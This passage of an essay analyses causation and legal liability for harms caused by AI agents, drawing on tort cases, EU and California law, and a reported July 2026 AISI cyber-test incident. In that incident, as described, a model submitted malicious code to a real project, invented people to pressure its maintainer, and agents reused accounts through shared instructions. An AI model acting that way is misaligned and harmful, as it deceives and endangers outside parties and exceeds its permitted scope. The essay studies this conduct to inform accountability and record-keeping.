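Each act is a but-for cause, so each is also a cause under all three versions of the Halpern–Pearl definition and under the Dec-POMDP definition. Each has a degree of responsibility of 1. The second act does not cancel the first under any of these definitions.

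The judges considered the nature of the second act, March's careless driving. It did not break the causal link, because the danger of parking there was that a careless driver might hit the truck. Four of the five judges said that the but-for test can't be the only test of causation and that common sense and policy also matter. Justice McHugh would have kept it as the only test and treated any further limits openly as policy. His view fits structural models best, because it separates what happened from who should pay.

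Agent-specific effects don't determine legal responsibility either. All of the Planner's effect on the files passes through Worker 1, but that would hardly excuse the Planner's operator, because the order was meant to make the workers delete the files.

The 30:70 split doesn't follow from the equation either. The Shapley value gives each side half. It would give the judge's figures only if a drunk March was 40 percentage points more likely to crash with the truck properly parked than a sober March was with the truck in the road. (This assumes that a sober driver and a properly parked truck would never have collided.) The judge had no such estimates. Courts that divide responsibility also compare how far each party fell below the standard of care, and March fell far below it.

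### Who pays, and how much

Under *proportionate liability*, each wrongdoer pays only its own share. Under *joint and several liability*, the victim can collect the full amount from any of them, and whoever pays can claim contributions from the others. Suppose a court assigns 60% of the loss in the deletion case to the Planner's operator and 40% to Worker 1's operator, and the Planner's operator is bankrupt. The owner recovers 40% under the first rule and 100% under the second.

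Proportionate liability resembles efficient rules for dividing blame, in which the shares add up to the whole. Joint and several liability has no close counterpart among those rules. It determines who bears the risk that a wrongdoer can't pay, and the formal models leave that risk out. Some places, such as California, mix the two. Defendants there are jointly and severally liable for economic losses such as medical bills, but each pays only its own share of losses such as pain and suffering.

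### When nobody can tell who did it

In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired shotguns at a quail and a pellet hit a third man in the eye. Nobody could show whose gun it came from, so the chance was 50% for each hunter, and neither would have been liable under the ordinary test. The Supreme Court of California held that both had been negligent and that each had to prove the pellet wasn't his. Neither could, so both were liable.

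The hunters are in much the same position as Chockler and Halpern's ten marksmen. A Blackstone-consistent rule would give both hunters a share of 0. The court preferred to risk holding a careless man liable for an injury he hadn't caused, because otherwise the victim would have received nothing.

*Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) concerned DES, a drug made by about 200 companies and taken by women during pregnancy. Some of their daughters later developed cancer. The California Supreme Court allowed a daughter to recover from each company she sued according to its share of the market, unless the company could show that it hadn't made the doses in question. Over many cases, a company with a fifth of the market would pay for about a fifth of the harm, although the amount would be wrong in almost every case. Similarly, the credit that a training algorithm assigns to an agent's actions is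 right on average but can be wrong in any one case.

In *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), several employers had exposed workers to asbestos, and doctors couldn't determine whose asbestos had caused the workers' cancers. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, accepted proof that an employer had materially increased the risk. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure of blameworthiness also depends on an increase in probability, but it doesn't require the harm to occur. In 2006 the Lords limited each employer's liability to its share of the risk, and Parliament reversed that decision for this type of cancer within months.

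These rules could help when agents from different operators use the same account and the log doesn't record which one acted. But both hunters were negligent, and a court would have much less reason to shift the burden of proof onto an operator that had taken proper care.

### Who answers for an AI agent

An AI agent has no legal personality and owns nothing, so a victim has to sue a person or an organisation.

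The case for holding the developer liable is strongest when every copy of a model has the same fault. The developer trained the model, could have tested it before release, and can correct every copy at once. It can usually pay damages or buy insurance. But it doesn't choose the agent's task or permissions, and a customer may have switched off the model's safeguards.

The deployer, the organisation that puts an agent to work, makes choices that can turn a bad output into a real loss, such as letting the agent delete files without confirmation. Employers already have to pay for wrongs that their employees commit at work, even if the employer was careful, and a similar rule could apply to deployers and their agents. But an employer can train and supervise a person, whereas a small firm may be unable to examine a model or predict what an update will change.

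If the user is the only person who wanted the harm, they are the obvious person to hold liable. It would be much harder to justify holding a consumer liable when they asked an agent to book a hotel and couldn't follow the hundreds of steps it took.

The overseer who approves an agent's actions often has the last chance to stop them. If that person has to approve hundreds of actions an hour, they have no real chance to do so. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a system they barely control.

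The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a *responsibility gap*. Their makers can't predict what the machines will do, so it seems unfair to hold the makers responsible, and nobody else has enough control. One reply is that releasing an unpredictable machine is a choice with foreseeable risks. The strength of this reply depends largely on whether responsibility requires foresight of the particular act or only of the kind of harm, which was enough in *March v Stramare*.

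Lawmakers can also close the gap in compensation by making someone pay without proof of fault, as they already do for defective products. Liability of this kind doesn't show that anyone deserves blame. If every developer and operator took reasonable care and their agents still combined to do harm, there may be nobody to blame, as may be true of some accidents without machines.

### The law in December 2026

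The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers software, including AI systems, and doesn't require proof of fault. The claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but several presumptions help:

- courts presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use;
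- they presume causation if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind that typically results from that defect;
- they presume a defect, causation or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that what they have to prove is likely.

The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. The second uses type causation, meaning what usually happens, as provisional proof of actual causation. To rebut it, the defendant has to show that this particular harm had another cause.

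The directive also requires courts to consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people are likely to use with a product when deciding whether it is defective. A third party's contribution to the harm doesn't reduce a company's liability to the victim. But only individuals can claim, and the directive doesn't cover data that they use for professional purposes. If the files in the deletion case belonged to a business, the business would have no claim under the directive.

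A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have covered claims based on fault. If a claimant proved a relevant breach of duty, courts could have presumed that the breach led to the AI system's output. The European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 after seeing no prospect of agreement, so each country's law still governs these claims.

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from avoiding liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability and argue that other people were at fault. Worker 1's operator could therefore argue that the Planner's operator was more at fault, but not that Worker 1 acted autonomously. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan push by several US senators to go further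 and impose civil and criminal liability on the makers and users of advanced models.

Courts and tribunals have so far looked for a person or company to hold responsible for what software does. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger its chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The same year, a federal judge in California let a discrimination claim proceed against Workday, whose software screened job applicants, on the theory that Workday was acting as the employers' agent. In March 2026 another federal judge in California ordered Perplexity to keep its Comet browser's AI agent out of customers' Amazon accounts, because the customers' permission probably didn't count as Amazon's permission. An appeals court soon put that order on hold.

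The 2020 Singapore case *Quoine v B2C2* involved interacting programs. Through an oversight, a currency exchange's software lost access to market prices, and a trading firm's program then sold cryptocurrency to other customers at about 250 times the going rate. The exchange cancelled the trades and the trading firm sued. To decide whether the firm had knowingly exploited a mistake, the court considered what its programmer knew and intended when writing the program. This test made sense because the program always did the same thing in the same circumstances. The test would be much harder to apply to a language model, because nobody writes its decisions in advance.

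### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked AI agents to break into a simulated computer network and find protected data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic, took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

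Without damage, a negligence claim would probably fail, but we can still ask what caused the attempt. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They restarted the run from just before the model submitted the code, but changed the summary of earlier work that the model relied on and replaced the internet with a simulator.

| Choice | Who made it | Would the attempt have happened otherwise? |
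|---|---|---|
| Allowing open internet access | AISI | Almost certainly not |
| Switching off the filters that block cyberattacks | AISI | Unknown, because the replays also ran without them |
| Misconfiguring the task prompt in some runs | AISI | Possibly, because agents sometimes misbehaved with correct instructions |
| Not telling the agent to avoid the open internet or deceiving people | AISI | Probably less often, because only 3 of 25 replays continued the attack after an explicit ban |
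| Having no monitoring designed to watch the test live | AISI | Possibly, but AISI might have stopped it sooner |
| Training and supplying Mythos 5 | Anthropic | It depends on which model replaces it, and when |

Järviniemi and colleagues added the ban to a summary that already contained 16 changes suggesting or stating that the target was real or that the agent was on the real internet. With those changes alone, the attack continued in every replay they observed. So telling the model the truth about its target was not enough to stop the attack, even though, when asked separately, it usually said that the attack would harm a real person. Adding the ban made a large difference, but the replays don't show what it would have done without the other changes or at the start of the original run.

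For Anthropic, whether a different model would have prevented the attack depends on when in the run we substitute it. In 100 simulated challenges, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Claude Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. Starting the test with either of the latter two would probably have prevented the attempt. But when Järviniemi and colleagues had them take over the original run just before the code submission, both frequently continued the attack. The newer models more often suspected that someone was testing their alignment, so their low rates may overstate how well they would behave elsewhere.

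The maintainer's refusal was a but-for cause of the project staying safe. If the maintainer had accepted the code and users had been harmed, the acceptance would have been a but-for cause of that harm. But it would have been a weak candidate for an intervening act, because the agent had invented people to get the code accepted.

The but-for test therefore identifies more than one choice as a cause and doesn't show which of them were wrong. If either closing internet access or supplying a model that respected its limits would have prevented the harm, the Shapley value splits the blame equally between AISI and Anthropic. The split is the same whether AISI opened internet access by mistake or for a good reason.

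Those reasons matter because of the duty to take reasonable care. AISI allowed internet access so that agents could download tools and so that it could measure what a capable attacker could do. It says such settings were common in the field, but that it didn't reconsider the risk quickly enough as models improved. Courts treat common practice as evidence of reasonable care, not as proof. In a US case from 1932, a tugboat company was liable for not carrying working radios even though most of its competitors didn't either. AISI (2026) has since accepted that test environments must prevent harm however a model behaves. For Anthropic, the question would be whether it took reasonable care in training and testing the model and in warning testers about its behaviour.

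A similar set of incidents shows how duty can distinguish cases with the same but-for cause. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models broke into real systems. Internet access was again necessary, but in these tests an evaluation partner had left it on by mistake and had told the models they were offline. The partner failed to check, whereas AISI made a deliberate decision that has to be judged on its merits.

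It is also becoming harder for developers to defend themselves by saying they did not expect an AI system's behaviour. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI found that the behaviour behind its agents' breach of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, had appeared in its research environment more than two months before the breach. In *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, Monroy expects that jurors may treat an AI system's unexpected conduct as a foreseeable result of poor safeguards.

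### What the records have to contain

AISI found that one agent had left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and that later agents had followed them. The name on an account therefore doesn't show which agent acted. AISI operated all the agents, so the organisation behind them was still clear. If the agents had different operators, a victim might be unable to prove whose agent caused the harm, just as the man the hunters shot couldn't prove which of them had hit him.

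To trace a harm to a particular agent and test its causes, investigators would need:

- an identifier for each run, which the operator's system attaches to every message and action and which the agent can't change or give away;
- a record of who set the task and granted the permissions, including any agent that passed the task on;
- the model version, the instructions, and whether internet access and safeguards were on;
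- the full input and output at each step, including any summary that replaced earlier text;
- the random seeds, or a working copy of the system that allows repeated replays.

Recording network access would have helped Anthropic search for incidents. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, but missed a set of tests that also had access. After finding the fourth incident in that set, it searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access.

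Companies also need to keep the records long enough for them to be available as evidence. The EU's AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months. But under the Product Liability Directive, a victim normally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable. Anthropic found the fourth incident in August, after it took place in January 2026, so a company that deleted its logs after six months would already have lost the evidence.
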